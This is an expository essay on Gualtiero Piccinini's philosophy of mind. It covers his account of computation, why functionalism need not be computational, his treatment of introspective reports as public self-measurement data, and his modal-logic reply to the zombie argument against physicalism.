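# Gualtiero Piccinini on consciousness, zombies and first-person data

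## Piccinini's questions about consciousness and the concepts they need

Gualtiero Piccinini is a philosopher at the University of Missouri who works on minds, brains and computers. He is best known for an account of what it takes for a physical object, a laptop or possibly a brain, to compute. He has also written about consciousness since 2003, the year he finished his doctorate in the history and philosophy of science at Pittsburgh. Piccinini's curriculum vitae gives this order for the main items:

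- 2003: *Data from Introspective Reports* and *Epistemic Divergence and the Publicity of Scientific Methods*.
- 2007: *The Ontology of Creature Consciousness*, a short commentary.
- 2009: *First-Person Data, Publicity, and Self-Measurement*.
- 2010: *How to Improve on Heterophenomenology* and *The Mind as Neural Software?*
- 2011: *Scientific Methods Must Be Public, and Descriptive Experience Sampling Qualifies*.
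- 2013: *From Phenomenology to the Self-Measurement Methodology of First-Person Data*, with Corey Maley.
- 2015: *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, with Zack Robinson and Maley, on whether consciousness is a by-product of evolution.
- 2017: *Access Denied to Zombies*.
- 2018: *The Evolution of Consciousness*, with Maley, and a conference paper, *Non-Computational Functionalism*.
- 2020: *Neurocognitive Mechanisms*, a book with a chapter on consciousness.
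- 2021: *The Myth of Mind Uploading*.
- 2021 and 2022: talks entitled "Qualitativism: Consciousness Consists of Physical Qualities".
- 2023 and 2024: talks entitled "Consciousness, Causal Powers, and Physical Qualities".

Most of the items up to 2013 are about method, specifically how a science can use people's reports of their experiences when nobody else can check those experiences. Piccinini had taken up the question of whether consciousness is physical by October 2005, when he gave a talk on zombies, though the paper didn't appear for another twelve years. The third question, whether consciousness is a kind of computation, grew out of the 2010 paper on neural software, which is mainly about something else. Most of the work since 2018 bears on this third question.

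### Consciousness in a physical world

Piccinini uses "phenomenal consciousness" to mean the qualitative aspect of subjective experience. When you burn your tongue on hot coffee, nerves fire, you put the cup down, and you remember to wait next time. You also feel pain, and that feeling is the phenomenal part.

Physicalism is the view that everything in our world, including pain, is physical or fixed by the physical facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an image adapted from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which God creates the physical universe from a complete specification in purely physical terms, covering the state of every particle at every time. For a physicalist, God then has nothing left to create, because a world with those particles in that arrangement already includes the pain in your sore tongue.

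For a property dualist there is more to do. Property dualism is the view that conscious properties are not physical and that physical properties do not fix them, so God would have to add the pain, perhaps by decreeing a law that ties it to a certain brain state. Had God skipped that job, you would be a zombie, a physical duplicate of a person who feels nothing. (Piccinini's zombie paper argues that physicalism could be true even if zombies are possible.)

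The type-identity theory, which dates from the 1950s, is a strict kind of physicalism on which each type of conscious state is identical to a type of lower-level physical state, much as lightning is identical to an electrical discharge. In the standard example, pain is the firing of C-fibres, a class of thin nerve fibres. If pain is literally C-fibre firing, an animal without C-fibres cannot be in pain, however it behaves when injured. Piccinini (2021), in the blog post *Consciousness, Computation, and Cognition*, counts this sort of consequence against the theory, since the same mental state seems able to occur in creatures with different physical makeups, which philosophers call multiple realizability.

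Functionalism was the popular solution. On this view, a state is a pain because of its causal role, which is to be caused by damage to the body and to cause wincing and a wish for the pain to stop. Creatures with quite different nervous systems could all have a state with that role. Piccinini complains about this view too, saying that consciousness "does not feel like it's just a matter of causal roles". But the complaint is hard to assess until we know which causal roles functionalists have in mind and whether all of them are computations.

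### What it takes to compute

Philosophers already had two accounts of what makes an object a computing system, and Piccinini accepts neither. On the mapping account, an object computes if some computational description maps onto its physical states. Piccinini points out that everything would then count as a computing system. Some cosmologists, for example, model galaxies with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by simple rules. If fitting the description were enough, galaxies would be running those programs as software, and we would learn nothing about brains from the claim that they compute.

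Under the semantic account, which is stricter, a system computes only if it manipulates representations, meaning states that stand for something. Piccinini's main objection is that computability theorists and computer designers identify computational states without asking what those states stand for.

Piccinini's own account of computation starts from mechanisms. A mechanism has parts with functions, and its capacities come from how those parts and functions fit together. The heart's function, for example, is to pump blood into the arteries; the noise it makes is not part of that function. Piccinini's 2018 definition of a computing mechanism is one whose function is to manipulate medium-independent vehicles in accordance with a rule.

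The vehicle is whatever the mechanism processes, such as voltages in a chip or beads on an abacus. The rule maps inputs, sometimes together with the system's internal state, to outputs, and it has to be general. A genuine random number generator produces strings of digits but computes nothing, because no rule generates them. Because the account refers to function, it allows for mistakes. A broken calculator that gives 4 when you divide 21 by 7 is still a calculator.

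Medium independence is the part that matters for consciousness. A process is medium-independent if we can define it without mentioning any particular physical material or effect. Piccinini's 2021 post gives the example of prime factorization. A chip can find the factors of 15 using two ranges of voltage, and a person can do it with pencil marks or pebbles. Any medium works if it has enough states that the system can tell apart and change as the rule requires.

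Lifting a cork out of a bottle, by contrast, is defined partly by a physical effect on a physical object. The bottle will stay shut even if you push pebbles around in a pattern that matches every movement of a corkscrew.

Corkscrews come in several designs, so lifting corks is multiply realizable, but it is not medium-independent because every design has to act on a cork. The same is true of digestion. Piccinini imagines sorting bites of food into protein bites, fat bites and so on, until a meal looks somewhat like a string of symbols. Digestion would still not be computation over the string, because it is not precisely sensitive to the order of the bites.

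The 2010 paper defined computation more narrowly, over strings of digits, where a digit is a state that belongs to one of a finite number of types. Medium-independent vehicles are a wider class that includes the continuous quantities analog computers use, and the wider definition allows for brains that are not digital.

The wider definition is disputed. In *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, Maley, one of Piccinini's regular co-authors, distinguishes two ways to understand medium independence and argues that the mechanistic account fails on either. This would be a problem for a general theory of computation. It is less damaging to Piccinini's views on consciousness, which require only that some functions are not computations. People who believe that everything computes will deny even that, but they then need another way to distinguish a calculator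 from a corkscrew.

### Why functionalism is not enough for a computational mind

In 2005 the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that functionalism is false because the brain is not a classical computer. He meant that it is not much like a Turing machine, an idealized device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of instructions. Piccinini opens *The Mind as Neural Software?* with this argument because Churchland assumes that functionalists must believe the brain is a classical computer. Piccinini separates three theses to show why this assumption is wrong.

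Functionalism: the mind is the way in which the brain is functionally organized.

Computationalism: the brain's functional organization is a computational one.

Computational functionalism: the mind is the brain's computational organization or, as the slogan has it, its software.

The third thesis requires both of the first two. Functionalism alone is not enough, because many things have a functional organization but compute nothing. A camshaft, for example, lifts an engine's valves and so lets in fuel. We explain the engine by what its parts do and how they fit together, without referring to a program. We explain nearly every organ in the body the same way. Computational functions are therefore a subset of functions, and in Piccinini's view a relatively small one. Even if the mind is a functional organization, whether the brain's organization is computational is an empirical question, and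 Piccinini thinks the only effective way to answer it is to study brains.

Many people missed this simple point because computation became part of the definition of functionalism early on and stayed there. The camshaft example came from Jerry Fodor, one of the founders of functionalism. But when Fodor defined psychological explanation in general, he described it as a list of instructions for producing behaviour, and camshafts do not follow instructions. Hilary Putnam, the other founder, used the table of a Turing machine as his main example of a functional organization. Fodor admitted in 2000 that he had conflated functionalism with computation.

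The inference also fails in the opposite direction, because a brain might compute constantly while pain depended on some other property of the brain.

Ned Block, John Searle and Tim Maudlin each described a system that performs the right computations and yet, to many readers, plainly understands or feels nothing. In Searle's version, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for shuffling the characters. Piccinini argues that such cases can show at most that computation does not suffice for understanding or for consciousness. Functionalism might still be true of the whole mind, although philosophers often took the cases to refute it. He does not put much weight on the cases, since people disagree about the intuitions behind them.

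David Chalmers makes the most serious attempt to close the gap between performing the right computation and having a mind. Even if a stomach needs more than the right computation, a mind might not. Chalmers holds that mental properties depend only on abstract causal organization, meaning the pattern of interaction among a system's parts regardless of what the parts are, and that a computation can capture any such pattern.

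Piccinini answers with a dilemma in a footnote. If the pattern is fine-grained enough to determine everything the system causes, it also captures digestion and combustion, so minds are not special. If it is coarse enough to leave out digestion, we have no reason to believe that it captures everything about the mind. This second half seems too quick, because Chalmers does have a reason. In his thought experiment, chips replace a person's neurons one at a time while behaviour stays the same, and it is hard to believe that the person's experience would fade without their noticing. The thought experiment may not persuade everyone, but Piccinini does not address it in the footnote.

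In the survey *Computationalism in the Philosophy of Mind*, Piccinini (2009) described computational functionalism as not very popular among philosophers, mostly because of worries about consciousness. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess AI systems for consciousness, it is probably the majority view among computer scientists. The same paper attributes a great deal of confusion to conflating computationalism with functionalism, and distinguishes at least five varieties of functionalism.

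### Why Piccinini thinks that cognition is computation

None of this makes Piccinini an opponent of the idea that brains compute. He accepts what he calls the computational theory of cognition, on which capacities such as perception and the control of movement have a computational explanation. What he does not accept is the computational theory of the whole mind, which extends the explanation to phenomenal consciousness. (The labels are a nuisance. Most people use "computational theory of mind" for the theory about cognition alone, and Piccinini apologizes for this in a footnote.)

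You can hold one view without the other because much cognition happens without experience. When you read a sentence, you work out its grammar without feeling yourself do it. A complete theory of how you do that could leave open why hot coffee hurts.

The computational theory of cognition goes back to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who noticed in 1943 that a neuron either fires or does not, and concluded that networks of neurons are digital computers. In the post *The Computational Theory of Cognition*, Piccinini (2021) agrees that these networks are computers but thinks they are not digital.

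One is about spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send to each other. He argues that the frequency and timing of spikes matter most to how the brain works. Flashes of light and pulses of current in a wire also have frequency and timing. If neural processes transform signals according to rules that depend on frequency and timing, then the vehicles are medium-independent and the processes meet the definition of computation.

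The other reason is that a nervous system has to control a whole body using information about the world that reaches it in very different physical forms. When you cross a road, light from a car reaches your eyes and pressure waves from its engine reach your ears. Piccinini (2022) argues in *Situated Neural Representations* that, to use both, the brain must convert them into internal signals that it can combine. Those signals are defined by their role in encoding the various sources and guiding action, not by their physical make-up. They are therefore again medium-independent, and processing them by rules is computation.

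Piccinini and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar argued in 2013 for what they describe as a weak version of computationalism. Digital computation needs strings of digits and analog computation needs continuous signals. A train of spikes is neither, because it is graded like a continuous signal but consists of separate pulses. Piccinini and Bahar conclude that neural computation is a distinct kind and needs its own mathematics. Michael Rescorla, who reviewed the 2020 book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubted that this would persuade anyone who thinks the mind is digital. Such people admit that they do not know how neurons would carry out digital computation, and they base their view on behaviour and theory. Piccinini concedes that the digital theory may be true of some psychological domains.

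A more basic objection is that neural signals are not medium-independent. Chirimuuta (2024), in *the case against medium independence*, bases this argument on energy use. Designers of digital computers isolate the few physical properties that carry the code from all the others, which takes a lot of energy, including the energy to run cooling fans. Brains have to use energy sparingly, so we should expect evolution to have used whatever physical properties were available, without separating those that carry the message from those that do not.

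Chirimuuta compares two ways of sending messages with a flock of sheep. You can build electric fences that keep the sheep only where the code allows, and then anything else that fits on the paths would work as well. Or you can let the sheep wander and gradually learn to read their movements. This second method takes fewer resources and conveys more, but you can no longer replace the sheep with goats, because you have learned to read how sheep move.

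The energy argument gives us reason to expect brains to work a certain way, but it does not show that they do. Piccinini can also answer that every implementation depends on its medium, even a pocket calculator's, and that the question is whether another medium could carry out the same process. The strength of that answer depends on how much of the brain's processing consists in the frequency and timing of spikes. If the chemistry at the junctions between neurons is part of the message and not just the means of delivering it, his argument from spikes is seriously weakened.

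Being wrong on this point would weaken Piccinini's position less than one might think. If neural signalling depends on its medium throughout, the brain's functions are less computational than he supposes, and his proposal that consciousness is functional without being wholly computational becomes easier to defend. The last step is an inference from the two positions, not Piccinini's own argument.

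## How reports about experience can be scientific data

Much of the evidence for theories of consciousness comes from people saying what they feel. A researcher who wants to know which brain activity goes with pain has to find out when the subject is in pain, usually by asking. Nobody else can feel the pain to check the answer. First-person data are data about people's mental states that researchers get from those people's reports or other behaviour.

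Many people have thought that first-person data are private. Some of them would ban the data because they hold that science must rest on public evidence. Others, whom Piccinini calls privatists, reply that we cannot study the mind without such data, so science must accept private evidence. In *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness* (1997), Alvin Goldman explains that scientific evidence is traditionally supposed to come from methods that different investigators can use and that lead them to agree. Introspection, or looking into one's own mind, seems to fail this test, yet cognitive scientists rely on it all the time. Goldman, a privatist like David Chalmers, thought that science should drop the requirement.

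In *First Person Data, Publicity and Self-Measurement* (2009), Piccinini rejects the premise that the two sides share and argues that first-person data are as public as any other data. He had already pointed out in *Data from Introspective Reports* (2003) that we handle reports about experience well enough in ordinary life. When a friend tells you what is on her mind, you learn from it without believing every word. Piccinini wants scientists to treat such reports the same way, but more carefully.

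### Why scientific methods have to be public

The argument starts with a general claim about science, which Piccinini defended in *Epistemic Divergence and the Publicity of Scientific Methods* (2003). A method is public if different investigators can apply it to the same questions and they get the same data when they do. Any other method is private.

A community that allows private methods risks what Piccinini calls epistemic divergence, in which investigators give different answers to the same question because their methods are not public. Suppose you and I disagree about whether a drug works, and each has evidence that the other cannot collect. Neither can show the other to be wrong, and collecting more evidence of the same kind will not help. Piccinini argues that scientific communities should use only public methods, and that they do.

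In *Scientific Methods Must Be Public, and Descriptive Experience Sampling Qualifies* (2011), Piccinini gives aura reading as his example of a private method. You stand someone against a white background and concentrate on the middle of their forehead for at least thirty seconds, and a coloured halo is supposed to appear at the edge of your vision. The method takes no special expertise, but most people who try it see nothing. If private methods were legitimate, we could leave the matter to the few who do see halos, and the study of auras would be part of science. Most investigators cannot get the data, so they cannot find out whether auras are correlated with anything else, such as illness.

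The comparison with first-person data is imperfect, because people have tried and failed to see auras, whereas nobody can try to feel another person's toothache. But privatists accept that outsiders cannot validate private data, which is the consequence that matters to Piccinini.

Piccinini holds that data must be reproducible, but that nobody needs to have actually reproduced them. This is his reply to the objection that plenty of good science rests on observations nobody repeated. For example, we do not reject a lone astronomer's observation just because no other person or instrument recorded it. Other astronomers could have looked, and we know enough about skilled observers to be confident that they would have seen the same thing.

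This reply works for the astronomer, but whether it works for pain depends on who the observer is. If the person in pain is the scientific observer, no second observer could have been in the right place, so the data are not reproducible even in this weaker sense.

### The subject as a measuring instrument

In Piccinini's view, the scientist is the observer. The subject serves as a measuring instrument that measures itself, and the report is the instrument's reading.

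In a hypothetical example, Ana is recovering from a knee operation and has joined a study of a painkiller. The researcher tells her that 0 means no pain and 10 means the worst pain she can imagine, and asks her to rate the pain she feels now, not her pain over the whole day. At ten o'clock she says "six".

A privatist would say that Ana has just made an observation and that the researcher has to take her word for it. Piccinini instead treats Ana as an instrument that has produced raw output, which at this stage is only a sound. The researcher records it, and anyone who plays the recording will hear the same word.

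To infer a fact about Ana's pain from the word she said, the researcher has to assume that she understood the scale, meant her knee and not her headache, and isn't exaggerating to get a stronger dose. Piccinini wants researchers to state such assumptions openly and to have explicit rules for encoding the data. A number needs little encoding, but if Ana had said "it sort of grinds, but I can live with it", somebody would have to classify the remark. Ideally, two people would do so independently, without knowing what the study is meant to show.

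Then the researcher calibrates the instrument. She might hold a warm probe against Ana's arm at several temperatures, in random order, without telling Ana the temperature. If Ana's ratings rise with the temperature, and Tuesday's ratings match Monday's, a six from her means roughly the same thing each time. If she answers "six" every time, the researcher should explain the scale again or leave her ratings out. Calibration matters because philosophers and psychologists often overestimate how far we can trust introspection, as Spener argues in *Calibrating Introspection* (2015).

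Finally, the researcher validates the reading against other evidence, such as whether Ana limps, whether she asks for more medicine, and whether her ratings fall further after the painkiller than after a dummy pill. If all this fits, the researcher can conclude that Ana was in moderate pain at ten o'clock. The method is public because another researcher who had asked the same question in the same circumstances would also have heard "six", without having to feel Ana's pain.

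Privatists will say that Ana still knows about her pain in a way that the researcher doesn't. Piccinini agrees that her access is more direct, since it is her pain. Mental states are private in that sense, but this doesn't make the data private, because data are pieces of information that scientists collect. Similarly, everyone in the room can read a thermometer that is under one patient's tongue.

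Piccinini goes further and claims that an outsider who can question Ana has access at least as accurate as her own. He argues that the outsider has her answers, may lack her biases about herself, and can use evidence that she doesn't have, which is one reason people go to counsellors. This claim seems too strong. Ana's answers may convey much less than she notices, and "six" leaves out nearly everything about what her knee feels like. But Piccinini's case doesn't depend on this claim, because her report, like an instrument reading, can be public and useful even if it loses most of the detail.

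### Six changes to Dennett's method

The philosopher Daniel Dennett also holds that first-person data are public. His method has the clumsy name of heterophenomenology, which means roughly the study of someone else's experience from the outside. The scientist treats a subject's reports as expressions of what the subject believes about her experience, and stays neutral about whether those beliefs are true. In *How to Improve on Heterophenomenology* (2010), Piccinini proposes six changes:

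1. Set consciousness aside. Researchers also use first-person data to study problem solving, schizophrenia and well-being, so the method should cover the mind in general.
2. Include other sources of first-person data besides reports.
3. Give up agnosticism about whether reports are true, and make the most plausible assumptions about what the data can teach us.
4. Interpret reports as evidence about the mental states themselves, not about the subject's beliefs about those states.
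5. Drop any remaining commitment to the idea that subjects cannot be wrong.
6. Recognize that treating the data as public has good effects on how scientists work.

The third change matters most. Dennett's researcher would record that Ana believes her pain is a six. If her ratings fall to two after she takes the drug, the researcher has learned that the drug changes what patients believe about their pain, but not whether it relieves the pain, which is presumably what patients want to know. Piccinini's researcher assumes that Ana's ratings track her pain, unless there is some reason to doubt it, and can therefore conclude that her pain has decreased.

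Dennett can fairly reply that he allows scientists to combine the reports with other evidence to build a theory of consciousness. They stay neutral about whether people's beliefs are true while collecting the data, but they can use the finished theory to judge which beliefs were true. Marcin Miłkowski, who defended Dennett in *A Note on Heterophenomenology*, a blog exchange with Piccinini, added that sincere reports are the best evidence we have about people's beliefs. He may well be right, but researchers who study pain mostly want to know about pain. They don't need to study beliefs first unless they have reason to suspect that the beliefs don't match the pain.

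The fifth change addresses a problem in Dennett's view. Dennett gives subjects "dictatorial authority" over how things seem to them, but also insists that people can be wrong about their experience. In a 2009 blog post, *Some Questions on Heterophenomenology*, Piccinini asked how these two claims fit together. He and Corey Maley later argued that Dennett's claim of authority has two readings. Sometimes Dennett treats subjects' beliefs as real causes of what they say. The claim that these beliefs are never wrong is then empirical, and Piccinini and Maley think it is false. At other times Dennett treats the beliefs as part of a fiction that the subject narrates. Subjects then can't be wrong, but only because they decide what is true in the fiction, as a novelist does.

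### The random beeper

Pain ratings are an easy case for Piccinini because researchers can vary the heat. Descriptive Experience Sampling, which the psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed with collaborators, is much harder. A subject carries a beeper that goes off at random during her day, and at each beep she writes down what she was experiencing just before it. The next day an investigator interviews her about her notes to get more detail and tries to correct any mistakes. Nobody controls the conditions, and the subject describes whatever is most peculiar to her experience, so researchers often cannot check the results by comparing her with other people.

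Hurlburt and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel tried the method together on a woman they call Melanie and published the interviews in 2007. Hurlburt trusts the results much more than Schwitzgebel does. Schwitzgebel, when asked whether the method was first-person or third-person, said he didn't know, "Nor do I care, much." He found no study that Goldman or Chalmers would permit but Dennett would forbid, and concluded that the dispute is only about how to describe what researchers do.

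Piccinini thinks that whether outsiders can check first-person data affects what researchers should do, and his best example is the subject who contradicts herself. On Goldman's view, as Piccinini reads it, only self-contradiction can show that first-person data are invalid. But Hurlburt told Piccinini that subjects in beeper studies contradict themselves a lot, and a researcher who discarded all their data would lose useful information. One of the two statements is probably closer to the truth. The researcher should ask more questions, look for independent evidence and collect more beeps. These steps make sense if outsiders can check the data, but someone who thinks the data are strictly private has no reason to take most of them.

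Piccinini admits that some privatists ignore their own theory when they run experiments and use the normal checks. He suggests that privatism may still make them careless, and complains that Antoine Lutz and colleagues, in a well-known 2002 study, did not report how many people had classified the subjects' reports or whether those people knew the hypothesis. The complaint is reasonable, but it is weak evidence that privatism caused the omission. Schwitzgebel is wrong that the two views lead to the same recommendations, but he may be right that the choice between them changes little in most laboratories.

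A more awkward problem is that Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel interviewed the same woman, Melanie, and came to different conclusions. Piccinini says that they disagree about how reliable the method is, and that Schwitzgebel would get Hurlburt's results if he trusted it as much as Hurlburt does. But an aura reader could also say that sceptics would get the same results if they trusted the method. Piccinini's definition allows a better answer, though he does not spell it out. Both men got the same data, since they heard the same words from Melanie, but they inferred different things from them. Aura reading differs because people who stare at a forehead and see no halo do not get the data at all.

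The most impressive evidence for the method comes from a subject called Fran. Her reports led Hurlburt to conclude that she could have up to ten visual images at once, that some lasted for hours or days, and that she did not separate figures from their backgrounds. He predicted that ambiguous drawings, such as the one most people see alternately as a vase and as two faces, would not alternate for her, and they didn't. Fran also used to watch three television sets at the same time, and could count money while following several conversations. Piccinini counts all of this as public validation. The behaviour is more convincing than the drawings, because the test with the drawings relied on Fran saying what she saw, and so used one report to confirm another. None of this evidence shows that she had as many as ten images rather than, say, six.

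The method can also correct people's general beliefs about themselves. Michael Kane, who has Tourette syndrome, had published an account of his inner life that described frequent inner speech. Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel (2011) write in *Presuppositions and Background Assumptions* that Kane was surprised when his beeper reports showed it was rare. This supports Piccinini's view that outsiders can improve on what subjects believe about themselves, although here they did so by collecting better reports from Kane.

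Schwitzgebel still sees plenty of room for error, because people reconstruct memories using what they already know. If you retell a story about a cricket match, you will rebuild it from what you know about cricket. Melanie may rebuild an image of warplanes from what she knows about warplanes, and do so again at the interview the next day. Hurlburt replies that memory over the first second or so is less prone to this, and that subjects get better at catching the moment with practice. But if Melanie has rebuilt the image wrongly, every interviewer will hear the same mistake. Public methods let researchers look for such errors but do not guarantee that they will find them.

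Hurlburt reports that when several investigators interview one subject, their conclusions agree. In *Participation in and Discussion of Descriptive Experience Sampling*, Hurlburt (2026) planned another joint interview for a University of South Carolina workshop, in which everyone attending would question a single participant. Joint interviews are a good way to teach the method, but they are a poor test of agreement because the interviewers hear each other's questions.

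### Whether there is anything to measure

All of this assumes that Ana and Melanie have some idea of what they are reporting. The philosopher Ruth Millikan doubts that they do. In a chapter of *Consciousness Inside and Out* (2014), edited by Richard Brown, she argues that there is no legitimate way to describe experience from the inside.

Millikan's argument is about how our ideas come to refer to anything. You can recognize your mother from the front or the back, by her voice or by her handwriting. Because these ways of recognizing her give consistent results, and other people agree with you, you have good evidence that your idea of her refers to one real person. Ideas can fail this test. People once thought they could feel caloric, a fluid that was supposed to be heat, but it didn't exist. Millikan says our ideas of experience never get tested at all. You cannot look at your experience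 of red from another angle or ask a friend to look at it, so for all you know, your idea of it refers to nothing, like the idea of caloric.

Piccinini and Maley, in *From Phenomenology to the Self-Measurement Methodology of First-Person Data*, agree that experience is not a public object. But electrons aren't public objects either, in the sense that nobody observes them directly. Physicists have still confirmed that electrons exist and rejected phlogiston, the substance that was supposed to escape from burning things. Psychologists can test ideas about experience in the same indirect way. Brown adds in the introduction that the self-measurement view can still be right even if subjects never form the right concepts of their experience, just as a thermometer measures temperature without having a concept of it.

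That seems a good answer for Ana, who only has to produce a number that goes up and down with her pain. It is less good for Melanie, who has to describe her experience in words. If the ideas behind those words are empty, it is unclear what her descriptions measure.

In *Phenomenal Experiences, First-Person Methods, and the Artificiality of Experimental Data* (2014), the philosopher of science Uljana Feest agrees with Piccinini that the data are public reports and not the experiences themselves. She is less confident than he is that anyone can confirm that reports of experience are true, because others can learn about an experience only through the person who has it. Ana's limp doesn't quite solve this problem, since we count limping as a sign of pain partly because people who limp tell us that they hurt.

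This circularity does not necessarily prevent reports from being used as data. In an example of Millikan's, scientists came to trust the temperature scale by building different kinds of instruments and finding that they agreed. Pain has a fair number of partly independent signs, so scientists can come to trust pain ratings to some extent in the same way. Reports of exactly how an imagined warplane looks are harder to check because there are hardly any such signs.

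Feest is more interested in how experiments shape the reports. In 1910 the psychologist Max Wertheimer showed people two lights, one after the other. With a gap of about 200 milliseconds they saw the lights alternate, and with a gap of 30 milliseconds they saw both at once. At around 60 milliseconds they saw movement, although nothing had moved. Wertheimer belonged to the Gestalt school, which held that we perceive wholes. Followers of Wilhelm Wundt thought that experience was built from simple sensations, so they showed people isolated stimuli and got reports of simple sensations. Both schools had robust results, but each had designed its experiments to suit its own theory, so repeating the experiments would not have settled which school was right.

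Even a small change in the question can change what people report. Schwitzgebel once gave people beepers and asked some of them whether they were feeling anything in their left foot. They reported more feeling there than people he asked about their whole body, left foot included. Pain researchers also have to choose what to ask. Many distinguish how strong a pain is from how unpleasant it is, though most patients would not do so unprompted. If Ana's researcher asks for two numbers, she will probably get two, and they may be perfectly repeatable, but she can't learn from them whether Ana's pain had two parts before she asked.

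## Why the possibility of zombies would not refute physicalism

Researchers could one day know exactly which brain activity goes with every pain rating and still disagree about whether the pain is that activity or something extra that accompanies it. Property dualists think it is something extra, and their best-known argument relies on zombies, the physical duplicates of people who feel nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* entry, such creatures would behave just like us, and some would even spend a lot of time discussing consciousness. Hardly anybody believes that zombies exist. But David Chalmers argues that physicalism is false if they are even possible:

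1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, then zombies are possible.
3. If zombies are possible, then physicalism is false.
4. Therefore, physicalism is false.

Let P be a complete description of our world in the terms of fundamental physics, plus the statement that nothing else exists. Let Q be some truth about consciousness, such as that someone is in pain. In step 1, "conceivable" means that an ideal reasoner would find no contradiction in "P and not Q", however long she thought about it.

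Physicalists usually attack step 1 or step 2. In *Materialism and the Metaphysics of Modality* (1999), Chalmers calls people who deny step 1 type-A materialists and people who deny step 2 type-B materialists. A type-A materialist thinks that zombies only seem conceivable. A reader of Piccinini's blog illustrated how this can happen. You can picture Pegasus by adding wings to a horse, but you probably haven't worked out where the wing muscles go, or whether a horse could run on bones light enough to fly with. Perhaps we overlook similar details when we picture zombies.

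Type-B materialists often point out that somebody who knows no chemistry can conceive of water without H2O, even though water is H2O and so no possible world has one without the other. Chalmers replies that this person is conceiving of something possible, namely a world whose lakes contain a different clear, drinkable liquid that only looks like water. He thinks nobody can make the same kind of mistake about pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain.

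In the 2006 blog post *Why the Zombie Conceivability Argument Is Unsound*, Piccinini sympathized with both replies but thought neither was decisive, because Chalmers had defended the first two steps so well. He proposed to grant those steps and attack step 3, which Chalmers calls "relatively uncontroversial" in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism* (2009). Piccinini set out the full argument in *Access Denied to Zombies*, which stays close to a version he wrote in 2006.

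### Which possible worlds count

A possible world is a complete way that things might have been. Something is possible if it is true in at least one world and necessary if it is true in all of them, but often only some worlds count. Nothing in our world travels faster than light. There may be a possible world with different laws of nature where spaceships do, but it doesn't count when engineers in our world ask what they can build. When we ask what is possible from a given world, we count only the worlds accessible from it. Saul Kripke, who worked out the idea in 1963, described them as "possible relative to" that world.

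A modal logic is a set of rules for reasoning about possibility and necessity. Philosophers commonly use one called S5 for metaphysical possibility, which is possibility in the broadest sense, whatever the laws of nature. In S5, anything that is possibly necessary is necessary. This rule and the others hold so long as accessibility is an equivalence relation, which means that:

- every world is accessible from itself;
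- if world B is accessible from world A, then A is accessible from B;
- if B is accessible from A, and C from B, then C is accessible from A.

All of these conditions hold if every world is accessible from every other. They also hold if we count one world as accessible from another only when the two have exactly the same laws of nature. The worlds then fall into groups, and no world in one group is accessible from a world in another. Piccinini's argument depends on S5 permitting closed groups like these.

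A model with four worlds shows the difference this makes.

| World | Does it have our physics (P)? | Does it have consciousness (Q)? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | Yes | Yes |
| Zombie | Yes | No |
| Rock, which contains only lifeless rock | No | No |
| Ghost, which contains only minds without bodies | No | Yes |

Suppose first that accessibility is universal. We then check all four worlds to find out whether "possibly, P and not Q" is true at Actual. It is, because Zombie has our physics without consciousness. So "necessarily, if P then Q" is false at Actual, which counts against physicalism.

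Now suppose that nothing inside the Zombie world changes, but Actual and Rock form one closed group, and Zombie and Ghost form the other. From Actual we may check only Actual and Rock. Actual has consciousness, and Rock doesn't have our physics, so neither is a world with P and not Q. So "possibly, P and not Q" is false at Actual, and "necessarily, if P then Q" is true there.

Zombies are still possible in the sense that one of the worlds in the model contains them, and they are possible relative to Zombie and to Ghost. But they are not possible relative to Actual, and Piccinini thinks that only possibility relative to Actual could refute physicalism about our world.

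We can't use the rules of S5 to determine which model is right, because they hold in both. When we evaluate a sentence at a world, we never look outside that world's group. Some philosophers reject S5. Nathan Salmon, for example, argues that a sculptor could have cast a particular bronze statue from a slightly different lump of metal, but not from a very different one. If she had used a slightly different lump, she could have used one that differed slightly more from the original. On this view, a world that isn't accessible from ours can be accessible from a world that is. Piccinini points out that anyone who accepts this can't assume that the zombie world is accessible either.

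But Piccinini overstates what closed groups of worlds can do. Chalmers says that in S5 "possibly, there is necessarily an omniscient being" contradicts "possibly, there is not necessarily an omniscient being". Piccinini replies that the two statements are consistent if they are true in different closed groups. They still contradict each other at any single world in every model of S5. He can say at most that each is true at some world, if we count worlds that are not possible relative to ours.

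### What physicalists should claim

Terence Horgan, David Lewis and Frank Jackson developed what is now the standard formulation of physicalism. In Jackson's version, physicalism is true if every world that is a minimal physical duplicate of ours is a duplicate of ours in all respects. A minimal physical duplicate has everything physical that our world has, with nothing added. We need the word "minimal" because a physicalist can accept that there might have been a world just like ours plus a few ghosts, since that possibility is no evidence that our world contains ghosts.

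On this formulation, a single possible zombie world is enough to refute physicalism. Piccinini therefore restricts the formulation to accessible worlds, so that physicalism is true at our world if every accessible minimal physical duplicate of our world is a duplicate in all respects. To refute this version, Chalmers has to show that the zombie world is accessible from ours.

But on Kripke's explanation, a world is accessible from ours only if everything true in it is possible in ours. Assuming that we are not zombies ourselves, the zombie world is accessible if property dualism is true in our world, but inaccessible if physicalism is true, because our physics without consciousness would then be impossible. Accessibility therefore depends on whether physicalism is true, and Piccinini concludes that Chalmers begs the question by assuming that the zombie world is accessible.

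Chalmers could fairly say that he already argues for access in step 2, because by "possible" he means possible relative to our world. On that reading, Piccinini hasn't granted step 2, and he looks like a type-B materialist with an unusual vocabulary. One of Piccinini's notes suggests an answer. Chalmers and Jackson think that we can establish what is metaphysically possible by logic alone. If so, we learn nothing about our world in particular by learning that zombies are possible, and we need another argument to show that they are possible relative to it. That seems reasonable, but it mostly takes us back to the old dispute about step 2.

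Piccinini also claims that physicalists already need to restrict which possible worlds are relevant to their thesis. Most think that physicalism is contingent, in Lewis's words "a merit of our world that not all other worlds share". In a world of disembodied minds, for example, the physical facts do not settle the mental facts. Piccinini infers that the link between the physical and the mental varies from world to world, and that zombie worlds might just be more worlds where the link fails.

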